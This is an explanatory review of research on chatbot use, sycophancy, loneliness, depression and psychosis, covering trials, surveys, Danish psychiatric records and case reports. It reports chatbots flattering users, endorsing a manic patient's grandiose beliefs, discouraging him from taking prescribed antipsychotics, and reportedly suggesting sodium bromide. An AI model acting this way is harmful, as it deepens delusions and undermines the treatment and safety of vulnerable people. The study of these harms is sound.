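Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they had gone back to AI, the difference in loneliness remained and was, if anything, larger (−0.16, p = 0.02).

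Compared with the correlation in Fang and colleagues' study, this is better evidence that chatbot use can make ordinary people lonelier, at least a little. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better.

Flattery probably had little to do with the result. Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot. A blunt chatbot could also reduce contact with other people, because its user would no longer need to ask a colleague for help. Studies that link chatbot use to loneliness may therefore be measuring this loss of contact rather than the effect of sycophancy.

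### A year with AI companions

The longest study followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users and invited them back about a year later, when 439 completed a second survey. Both surveys covered how large a part the chatbots played in people's lives, how much people used them for companionship and confided in them, and how well people felt their lives were going.

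Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and for use at the time of the second survey (β = −0.03, p = 0.509). They did find an indirect link, because people who used the chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, when intensive use went with lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives −0.03, so someone whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route, which is a tiny difference.

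Less time with other people seemed to account for most of the link. Heavier users in the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Chatbots may take the place of friends, but the data also fit people turning to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they could not check how sociable people had been at the start. This part of the analysis relies on answers that people gave on the same day, even though the surveys were a year apart.

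Only 37.1% of the original participants returned for the second survey, mostly because 59.5% were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers could not contact them. About nine in ten of those who were still active completed it.

The second survey nevertheless under-represents heavy users, who matter most to the question, and people who had been doing well. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity of use at the start, and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being.

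The absence of some heavy users could bias the results in either direction. Some may have made friends, found work and stopped doing surveys for money, and leaving them out would make heavy use look worse than it is. Others may have become too unwell to take part, and leaving them out would make it look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by modelling who returned, using people's first answers and the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. This can account for heavy users being less likely to return, but it cannot reliably account for what happened to the missing people during the year. The links are so weak that even a modest difference between those who returned and those who did not could produce them or hide stronger ones.

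The study also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers did not measure how often the characters agreed with their users. Talking to a character would take up the same amount of a user's time whether it flattered them or argued with them.

In the second survey, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of the relationship involved companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people who start out treating a chatbot as a tool or a game may later treat it as company, a change that a three-week trial would probably miss.

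### What the chatbot remembers

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot kept no information from earlier sessions, but people still felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on. Many commercial chatbots do keep a record of past conversations or a short profile of the user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study described in the MIT summary mentioned earlier, which linked such records to more agreeable replies. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, each in one continuous conversation, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five language models new requests for personal advice, with or without material from these conversations, and another model judged whether each reply told the user that they had done anything wrong.

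A short profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Neither changed GPT 5.1's agreement significantly, so memory does not always make a model more agreeable.

Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user. A long conversation may therefore be enough to make some models more agreeable, even without information about the user.

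Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* slightly overstates this evidence, because Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without a user's history and did not track whether agreement increased from day to day. The students also did not use the more agreeable advice in their daily lives, so the study shows how the chatbots changed but not whether their users did.

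If the effect holds in commercial products, the reset histories in the three-week trial matter for two reasons. First, a neutral chatbot with a memory might not stay neutral, so ordinary users could gradually end up with a sycophantic chatbot without choosing one. Second, the trial's sycophantic chatbot was instructed to agree, but without a memory it could not build on its agreement in earlier sessions. A chatbot that remembers can treat last week's suspicion about a colleague as settled and add this week's remark to it. Such consistency helped to sustain the delusional conversations described earlier, but the trial's chatbot started afresh every other day, so it could keep this up for 20 turns at most.

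Memory also has benefits. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues gave some people a version of GPT-4o that had detailed information about them. These people followed its advice more often and reported higher well-being than those with an impersonal version. Advice probably improves when the adviser knows the person. But people might also be more likely to follow flattering advice from a chatbot that knows them, and no published trial appears to have tested a sycophantic chatbot that remembers its users for weeks.

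The studies differ even more from the severe cases in how much people used the chatbots. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that they had discovered a new mathematical formula and were a real-life superhero. If each of the 12 sessions in the three-week trial took half an hour, participants spent six hours with the chatbot, a fiftieth as long. Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged about 11 messages a day.

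Longer trials alone would not close this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all participants with a chatbot the same schedule and ended each conversation after 20 turns. Someone in the early stages of mania might have continued until morning, but would have had to stop at the same limit as everyone else.

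## Surveys comparing people at high and low risk of psychosis

Surveys can measure people's mental health and ask how they use chatbots in their own time, whereas in a trial researchers decide how often people use them. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific in July 2025. People are most likely to first develop a psychotic disorder at around this age.

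Participants answered the PQ-B, a screening questionnaire with 21 questions about early or mild psychotic symptoms. They also rated how much each symptom distressed them, and Buck and Maheux counted a total distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk. They removed 44 people who had failed an attention check and 7 who had left too many questions blank. Of the remaining 952, 846 had used a chatbot, of whom 241 were at elevated risk and 605 at low risk.

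More than a quarter of these young users therefore counted as being at elevated risk, though such a score is not a diagnosis.

### How the two groups use chatbots

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but those who had tried one used it more often and in more personal ways.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
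| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Typically spends over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees AI as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in session length, although the article's abstract lists it too. People at elevated risk used chatbots more often, but their sessions were not clearly longer.

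Psychosis risk scores also correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (r = 0.33) than with using it for routine tasks (r = 0.15). An r of 0 means two things are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they rise together perfectly.

In the formal models, a chatbot's agreement misleads users more if they give it more weight, and people may well give more weight to a chatbot they regard as a therapist. If so, people at elevated risk are more exposed, but so are the 22% of low-risk users who also see AI as a therapist.

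### Higher rates, similar numbers

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI and counted how many people agreed or strongly agreed with each. People at elevated risk endorsed each one more often. The table gives shortened versions of five statements.

| Statement | Elevated risk (of 241) | Low risk (of 605) | Low-risk share of everyone who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
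| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 68 (28.2%) | 53 (8.8%) | 44% |
| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 58 (24.1%) | 42 (6.9%) | 42% |
| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 43 (17.8%) | 22 (3.6%) | 34% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 41 (17.0%) | 19 (3.1%) | 32% |
| AI systems are basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 74 (30.7%) | 89 (14.7%) | 55% |

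Users at elevated risk were about 3.2 times as likely as low-risk users to agree with the first statement. But there were 2.5 times as many low-risk users, so they still made up 53 of the 121 people who agreed (44%). Low-risk users also accounted for 44% of agreements across all 16 statements (638 of 1,453).

People at elevated risk were 2.1 times as likely as people at low risk to see AI as a therapist, but the low-risk group was 2.5 times as large, so most of the people who saw AI that way (133 of 245) were at low risk. The same is true of any outcome that is less than 2.5 times as common in the elevated-risk group.

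If vulnerable people are rarer than in this survey, as the clinicians' estimate of 5% to 15% implies, the balance shifts further toward low-risk users. The next table applies the two rates for the first statement, 28.2% and 8.8%, to 1,000 imaginary users.

| Vulnerable users | Vulnerable users who agree | Other users who agree | Other users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 (as in the survey) | 80 | 63 | 44% |
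| 150 | 42 | 74 | 64% |
| 50 | 14 | 83 | 86% |

This is only an illustration, because a stricter definition of vulnerability would change both rates. But it shows why both Sam Altman and Cheng and colleagues could find support in the same data. The problem occurs at a higher rate among vulnerable people, but many of the cases are among everyone else.

The elevated-risk group's higher rate of agreement and the number of low-risk people who agreed both matter to a company designing safeguards. Safeguards that protected only people who scored high on the PQ-B would miss 53 of the 121 people who agreed. If safeguards lowered the elevated-risk group's rate to that of the low-risk group, 21 people in the elevated-risk group would agree instead of 68, and the total would fall from 121 to 74.

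These are counts of people who agreed with a statement, not of people who came to harm. A student might agree that AI can reveal that they are "special, unique, or powerful" because a chatbot praised their unusual writing style, and then forget about it, while someone else might agree because they believe they have been chosen to save the world. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports medical records of patients whose psychosis worsened during chatbot use, but we cannot predict from a survey answer who will become such a patient.

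### Why the answers are hard to interpret

Participants answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first, or whether something else, such as loneliness, led to both.

The two questionnaires also overlap. Someone who suspects that other people are trying to control them can report this on the PQ-B and again when a statement about AI mentions it. The total scores had a correlation of 0.40, some of which may come from measuring the same beliefs twice. Buck and Maheux acknowledge the possible overlap. Among low-risk users alone, the correlation was only 0.11.

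Careless answers are a particular problem when few people agree with a statement. Someone who clicks at random through the whole survey will report about ten of the 21 symptoms with middling distress, score around 30, and be placed in the elevated-risk group. They will also have a 40% chance of agreeing with each statement about AI, because two of the five answers count as agreement. Twenty such people would add about eight agreements to every statement, a noticeable part of the 41 who said that AI gave them facts about people working to harm them. The attention checks will have removed some random clickers, but probably not all.

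Careless answers could also inflate the low-risk figures. If 18 of the 605 low-risk users answered the screening questions carefully but then clicked at random, about seven of them would agree with any given statement. Only 19 low-risk users agreed with the statement about harm.

Buck and Maheux did not ask what the chatbots had said, which is the survey's most important gap on the question of sycophancy. If a person believes that AI has shown them how others control their actions, the chatbot may have readily agreed with them. They may also have read a hidden meaning into a neutral answer, or ignored a chatbot that told them they were mistaken. The survey is good evidence that people at elevated risk use chatbots more intensively and more often connect them with unusual beliefs, but it provides no evidence about whether sycophancy affects these people more than it affects others.

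### Seeing AI as conscious

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveyed a more varied sample for *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. The 1,055 participants, from around the world, filled in the Peters Delusions Inventory, which measures how prone people in the general population are to delusional ideas. CIP calculated how strongly their scores correlated with their answers about chatbots, rather than dividing them into high and low scorers.

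People with higher scores were more likely to think that AI can sense or perceive them (r = 0.52). This correlation is strong for a survey but leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Higher scorers were also more likely to hide from their family or therapist how much they used AI (r = 0.42), and to seek validation from AI for beliefs that people around them had dismissed (r = 0.37).

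The last finding suggests one way sycophancy could do more damage to vulnerable people even if it changed everyone's beliefs equally. Most people whose friends reject an idea will probably drop it or argue with their friends. If delusion-prone people take the idea to a chatbot instead, they will get more agreement from it, and on the subjects where agreement is most dangerous.

However, the same people were also more likely to feel patronised by the AI (r = 0.39) and suspicious of its support (r = 0.365). CIP suggests that support without any pushback can seem insincere. A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. This would produce moderate correlations between almost any two statements, and could also explain why people with higher delusion scores were more likely to call chatbots "cute" (r = 0.43).

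Among users in general, CIP found that 44.5% said AI made them more certain about important beliefs, while 4.8% said it made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. If these self-reports are accurate, far more people became surer of their beliefs than could plausibly be prone to delusions. CIP attributes the difference to sycophancy, but people may also become more certain because they looked something up and turned out to be right.

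In addition, 13.7% said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. This figure can't be read as the share of users affected, because several people may know the same person and none of them can easily tell what the chatbot contributed.

### Patients at a German clinic

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed people with diagnosed disorders who were making their first visit to a psychotherapy clinic at a university hospital in western Germany. Of the 812 patients who answered between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1%) said they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Most of those who named a product had used ChatGPT, and hardly anyone had used a chatbot designed for mental health.

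Of the 197 chatbot users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of these (68%) had not found it helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, users rated the chatbots' usefulness at 57 and their trustworthiness at 50 on average. These patients were thus not especially credulous. One complained that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

Whether an answer is helpful does not determine whether it is harmful, though. One patient with bulimia was using a chatbot to lose weight. Other patients asked repeatedly whether a bodily symptom could mean a serious illness. Reassurance may calm someone with health anxiety for an hour but strengthen the habit of asking. A healthy person could get the same diet plan or reassurance without harm. In such cases, the danger depends more on the illness than on how much the chatbot agrees.

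Patients with an anxiety disorder were more likely to have used a chatbot for their mental health (odds ratio 1.75, where 1 means no difference, after adjusting for age, sex, education and other diagnoses). Patients with eating disorders also seemed to use them more, but this was mainly because they were younger.

The survey by Diel and colleagues provides almost no evidence about psychosis because only five of the 812 patients had a psychotic disorder, and only two of those five had used a chatbot for their mental health. The survey also had no comparison group without a diagnosis, and another 236 patients did not answer the main question.

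A study by Dorit Hadar Shoval allows a rough comparison between more and less distressed people. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult AI users turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. By the same arithmetic as in the psychosis survey, most people seeking this kind of help from AI are not severely distressed, unless about a third or more of all users are.

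### Chatbot use and depression

Depression is far more common than psychosis, so surveys can measure its relationship with chatbot use more precisely. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 20,847 people gave in April and May 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms.

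People who used AI once a day scored only about 1.1 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored only about 0.9 points higher. If AI were making people depressed, we might expect the heaviest users to be more depressed than those who used it once a day.

Even if daily use caused the whole difference in depression rates (25.9% versus 32.0%), it would account for only about 130 of the sample's 5,485 cases of depression, because only one person in ten used AI daily. As Perlis and colleagues point out, it is equally possible that depressed people turn to AI more.

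What people use AI for seems to matter more than how often they use it. In the American survey, personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, asked 3,283 Chinese university students how often they used AI for study or work, and found no association with depressive symptoms or life satisfaction. The two results are consistent, since students who use AI for tasks such as translating articles give it little occasion to flatter them about their private lives.

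The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. The symptoms could plausibly come first, because people who feel unwell have more health questions.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire, so they did not have to rely on people's memory of their own use. People with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness, relationships and their mental health, often late at night. ChatGPT did not refer them to professional help more often than it referred other people.

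The researchers also tried to identify people with depressive symptoms from their language. Given one person with symptoms and one without, their method would correctly pick the person with symptoms about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that used this method to make its chatbot less agreeable only for depressed users would therefore often choose the wrong people.

### Loneliness over a year

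Researchers can at least see which change comes first if they question the same people repeatedly. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. They asked participants four times how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how isolated they felt.

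People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased this use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This would be a vicious circle in which isolated people are more exposed to an effect chatbots could have on anyone.

The finding that chatbot use predicts later isolation is less certain than the finding that isolation predicts later chatbot use. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

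Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who have few social contacts and seek emotional support from the chatbots, which suggests that these users may be more at risk. Zhang and colleagues, who followed Character.AI users for a year, list loneliness, support from other people and previous mental health among the traits that might explain why only some users withdraw from others. They did not test any of these traits in their data.

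## Psychiatric records and case reports

Unlike survey researchers, psychiatrists see people when they are ill, and their notes sometimes mention a chatbot.

### Ten million notes from Denmark

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, Østergaard reasoned that the conversations seem real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. By this reasoning, a chatbot could worsen delusions without flattering the user. Østergaard has since put more weight on agreement, saying in *New research*, a 2026 press statement from Aarhus University, that chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user's beliefs".

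The statement accompanied a study of medical records, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026). The study covered all 53,974 people who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched the 10.7 million notes from that period for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten ChatGPT-generated misspellings of each, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients.

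Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked for chatbot use that might contribute to a patient's symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods. They found 38 patients with such use and classified each by the main problem.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
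| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, ADHD symptoms, stress, other | 16 in total, fewer than 5 each |

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Twenty used them for practical tasks.

Delusions were the most common problem, as Østergaard had predicted, but it is unclear how many of the 38 cases involved sycophancy. A chatbot can give a patient calorie counts or suicide methods without agreeing with anything the patient believes. The study also counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, and someone who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them may believe it whatever ChatGPT replies. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual patients, and clinical notes contain what staff wrote down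 rather than the conversation itself. Østergaard's explanation is plausible for many of the 11 patients with delusions, but the study did not test it.

### Why 38 in 53,974 is not a rate

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because Olsen and colleagues counted only patients whose notes linked a chatbot to their symptoms.

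Nobody asked the Danish patients systematically about chatbots. The study could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, a staff member thought it worth recording, and the note contained one of the 22 search terms. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini", "Character.AI" or "an AI". The 53,974 patients also include people who never used a chatbot, and may include some whose last appointment was before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

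Calculating the rate of harm among chatbot users requires knowing how many patients used chatbots, and Diel and colleagues note that such estimates are largely missing for clinical populations. If the share of Danish patients who consulted a chatbot about their mental health was the same as at the German clinic (30.1%), about 16,200 did so, and the 38 cases would be 0.23% of them. If staff recorded only one harmful case in ten, the true rate would be 2.3%. If they recorded every case, but the chatbot made things worse in only half of them, it would be 0.12%. These assumptions are all guesses, and the resulting rates differ by up to a factor of 20.

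The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over the period. Aarhus University describes this as an increase in notes about potentially harmful use, but in the article the increase covers all notes containing a search term, including those about harmless use. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness. More patients were probably using chatbots too, so the trend does not show that chatbots became more dangerous.

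The notes also do not show that a chatbot made anyone worse. If a patient with bipolar disorder slept two hours a night and wrote to ChatGPT until dawn about a plan to buy an airline, the psychiatrist's note would read the same whether the chatbot use caused the mania or resulted from it. Many patients relapse without using a chatbot, and Olsen and colleagues point out that no one knows how these 38 would have fared without one. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar patients who did not use chatbots.

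Østergaard accepts that the study does not prove causation, but argues that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as medical caution, since a doctor doesn't need proof to ask a patient about late-night conversations. But the 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively are a reason not to tell every patient to stop. And because everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, it cannot show whether people without a mental illness are at less risk.

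### A manic episode with a transcript

Case reports cover far fewer people in far more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to a British emergency department with his partner and a friend. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He later gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT.

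About a week earlier, at a recreational event, he had taken roughly 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that someone should study its link with AI.

He began talking to GPT-4o after taking the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. He first asked about magic mushrooms and how to manage anxiety after taking them. As his questions grew stranger, the chatbot mostly went along. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he wondered whether he had created a parallel universe, it said he was not crazy and "might be a prototype for what's next".

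He did have doubts. When he asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It thus treated his doubt as a sign that he was well. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake an inner awakening for mania or psychosis. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

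The chatbot gave him some reckless advice, but it also told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. He did not ask for flattery in the transcript, although he may have done so in another conversation.

The drugs came first, and Shah and Morrin consider them the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Lack of sleep can also bring on mania, and the man was under strain from his job, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier. His recovery does not help separate these causes because in hospital he took olanzapine and sleeping pills, stayed off drugs and followed a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", all at the same time.

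The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, because the man gave its advice as a reason for refusing olanzapine. But he might have refused it without that advice. People with mania often feel too well to want medication, and he declined olanzapine again weeks later in a private hospital, after agreeing to restrict his use of chatbots.

His own account gives the chatbot a larger role than his doctors' account does. He writes that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it, until he was ignoring his family, friends and doctors. In the terms of the formal models, he gave its agreement a lot of weight, and he had learned to do so while he was well. Millions of healthy people have also found AI useful. He also reports that another language model, given the same prompt, suggested that he speak to a doctor. One comparison proves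 little because replies vary between conversations, but it suggests that a different product might have led him to seek help sooner.

### Four more patients

Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, summarise other published reports. Four of the patients differ in instructive ways.

| Patient | Known risk factors | Part played by AI | What happened |
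|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, who believed she was communicating with a dead relative | Depression, anxiety, stimulant use, about two sleepless nights | GPT-4o told her "you're not crazy" | Hospital and antipsychotics; symptoms returned after she stopped the medication and kept using AI |
| Man, 19, with a first episode of psychosis | Social anxiety, isolation | A chatbot he knew as "Noah" supported his fear of medication | Improved after switching to long-acting injections, with help to use chatbots more safely and more contact with people |
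| Man, 41, who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work on AI | Earlier drug-induced psychosis, cannabis and steroid use, very little sleep | Increasingly long working hours with AI tools | Emergency department |
| Man, 60, with paranoia and hallucinations | No reported psychiatric history | Chatbot advice reportedly led him to replace table salt with sodium bromide | Bromide poisoning |

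The woman's psychiatrists described her psychosis as new-onset. Her delusions were new, but she already had psychiatric diagnoses and had gone without sleep while using stimulants, which can bring on psychosis by themselves. Her relapse could be due to the chatbot, being off her antipsychotic, or both. The case would have been more informative if she had relapsed while still taking the antipsychotic, or had stayed well without either the drug or the chatbot.

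The 19-year-old was already psychotic, and the chatbot seems to have harmed him by telling him that "all chemicals are poisons". His doctors first thought his illness was resistant to treatment, but he was not taking his tablets as prescribed. He improved on an injection that lasts for weeks and works even if a chatbot later argues against it, which suggests that missed medication was a large part of the problem. This case and the British one suggest a specific danger for people who are already ill. Mentally healthy users have no antipsychotics to refuse, though a chatbot could perhaps talk someone out of taking blood pressure tablets in the same way.

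Flattery may have played no part in the 41-year-old's case. His delusion involved AI, which also kept him up at night, as another demanding job might have.

The man with bromide poisoning is the only one of the four with no reported psychiatric history. If the chatbot did suggest bromide, its advice led to psychosis in someone who had been mentally well. But the poison caused the psychosis, and the chatbot's mistake was giving bad medical information rather than agreeing with a false belief. Such harm can happen to ordinary people and has little to do with sycophancy.

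### How a few cases become many

Abesadze and colleagues reviewed 35 publications, which they describe as 35 reported instances of psychotic symptoms linked to AI. The publications include a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students, several opinion articles, a review of newspaper stories, and the Danish records study, which is counted as a single "case", so 35 is not the number of patients. They also chose cases for detailed description partly because the reports documented AI use before the symptoms began or worsened, so the fact that AI use came first in those cases reflects how they were selected.

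Press reports are an even more selective source. Chung et al. (2026) examined media coverage of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI and found that it concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Of the 60 articles with relevant information, 51 included calls for regulation. Journalists would not report on a man who tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are watching him, is told that this is unlikely and goes to bed. Press reports can therefore suggest that a kind of harm exists, but they cannot show how often it happens or, as Chung et al. acknowledge, whether the chatbot caused it.

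In October 2026, the online magazine Futurism reported on new research under a headline saying that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms" (Dupré, 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*). The article lists outcomes such as addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. The research is *Tool or Companion?*, a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by a team from Northeastern University London and King's College London.

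The paper argues that emotional relationships with chatbots could do harm because simulated empathy, excessive validation and the habit of treating a chatbot as a person "may gradually alter" how users see themselves and others. It separates the mechanisms that have direct evidence from those that remain hypotheses, and sets out research to test them. It also cites a study in several countries that linked attachment to chatbots with less loneliness and a greater sense of support.

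Dupré mentions that the paper draws on existing research and that chatbots may have benefits, but the headline presents possible causes as established ones. The paper adds no evidence that chatbots make people ill beyond the Danish records and the published case reports. It is useful for its hypotheses, some of which concern users in general and not only those with a mental illness.

### Can a chatbot start a psychosis?

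Psychiatrists broadly agree that a chatbot could make an existing delusion worse, but disagree about whether it could cause psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues reviewed the early reports in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (*The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026). They argue that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional ideas, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it is not clear whether chatbots can cause a new psychosis in people without that vulnerability.

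Some reports seem to show that sycophantic chatbots can harm people with no mental illness. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a man with no history of mental illness whom a chatbot convinced that he was living in a simulated reality controlled by AI. If that description is complete, people can develop severe delusions without an earlier mental illness. But in a press report, "no history" usually means that neither the man nor his family knew of one. He could have had a mild manic episode years earlier that nobody recognized.

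Doctors face a similar problem, because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often become apparent only with a first episode. The British patient had no psychiatric history when he arrived at the hospital, yet Shah and Morrin say that only long-term follow-up could show whether he has bipolar disorder. What ChatGPT told him won't change, but his doctors may conclude that he was vulnerable all along if he becomes manic again without taking drugs, and will probably blame the mushrooms if he stays well.

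The answer also depends on whether temporary risk factors count as vulnerability. If they do, the drugs and lost sleep made the British patient vulnerable. Of the patients described above, only the man with bromide poisoning may have had neither lasting nor temporary risk factors, and his psychosis had a chemical cause.

A well-documented case with no known risk factor would still not settle whether chatbots harm ordinary users, because some people develop psychosis for no apparent reason and many of them now use chatbots. At an assumed rate of 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people each year, 500 million users would have 150,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of these people would talk to a chatbot for hours as they fell ill, because it is available at any hour and stays on the subject, and their transcripts could be as alarming as the British one.

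Suppose chatbots double the risk for one user in a hundred. That would add 1,500 episodes a year, a rise of 1%. The harm to those people would be real, but psychiatrists would see much the same sort of patient as before, and national statistics would barely change.

A transcript can at least show who raised an idea first. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the chatbot brings up a secret mission, the delusion did not begin with the user. But the user might have developed a different delusion without the chatbot. People with psychosis have long built their beliefs from things around them, including radio and television, and the source of a belief's content is not necessarily the cause of the illness.

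Researchers could get better evidence by comparing people at low risk who use chatbots heavily with similar people who rarely use them, and counting first episodes in each group over several years. At the rate assumed above, 100,000 participants would have about 30 first episodes a year, so the study would have to be very large or rely on national health registers. Heavy users might also differ from light users in ways the researchers had not measured.

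A search for new cases of psychosis may miss other serious harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, reports that clinicians have seen a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also describes users who report a profound and destabilising "spiritual awakening" that no one recognises as a mental illness. Such a person might leave a marriage or a job because of what a chatbot told them without ever appearing in a psychiatric record.

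## Chat logs, company statistics and scripted tests

Unlike psychiatric notes, chat logs show what the chatbot wrote before and after a user expressed a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using a chatbot.

### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

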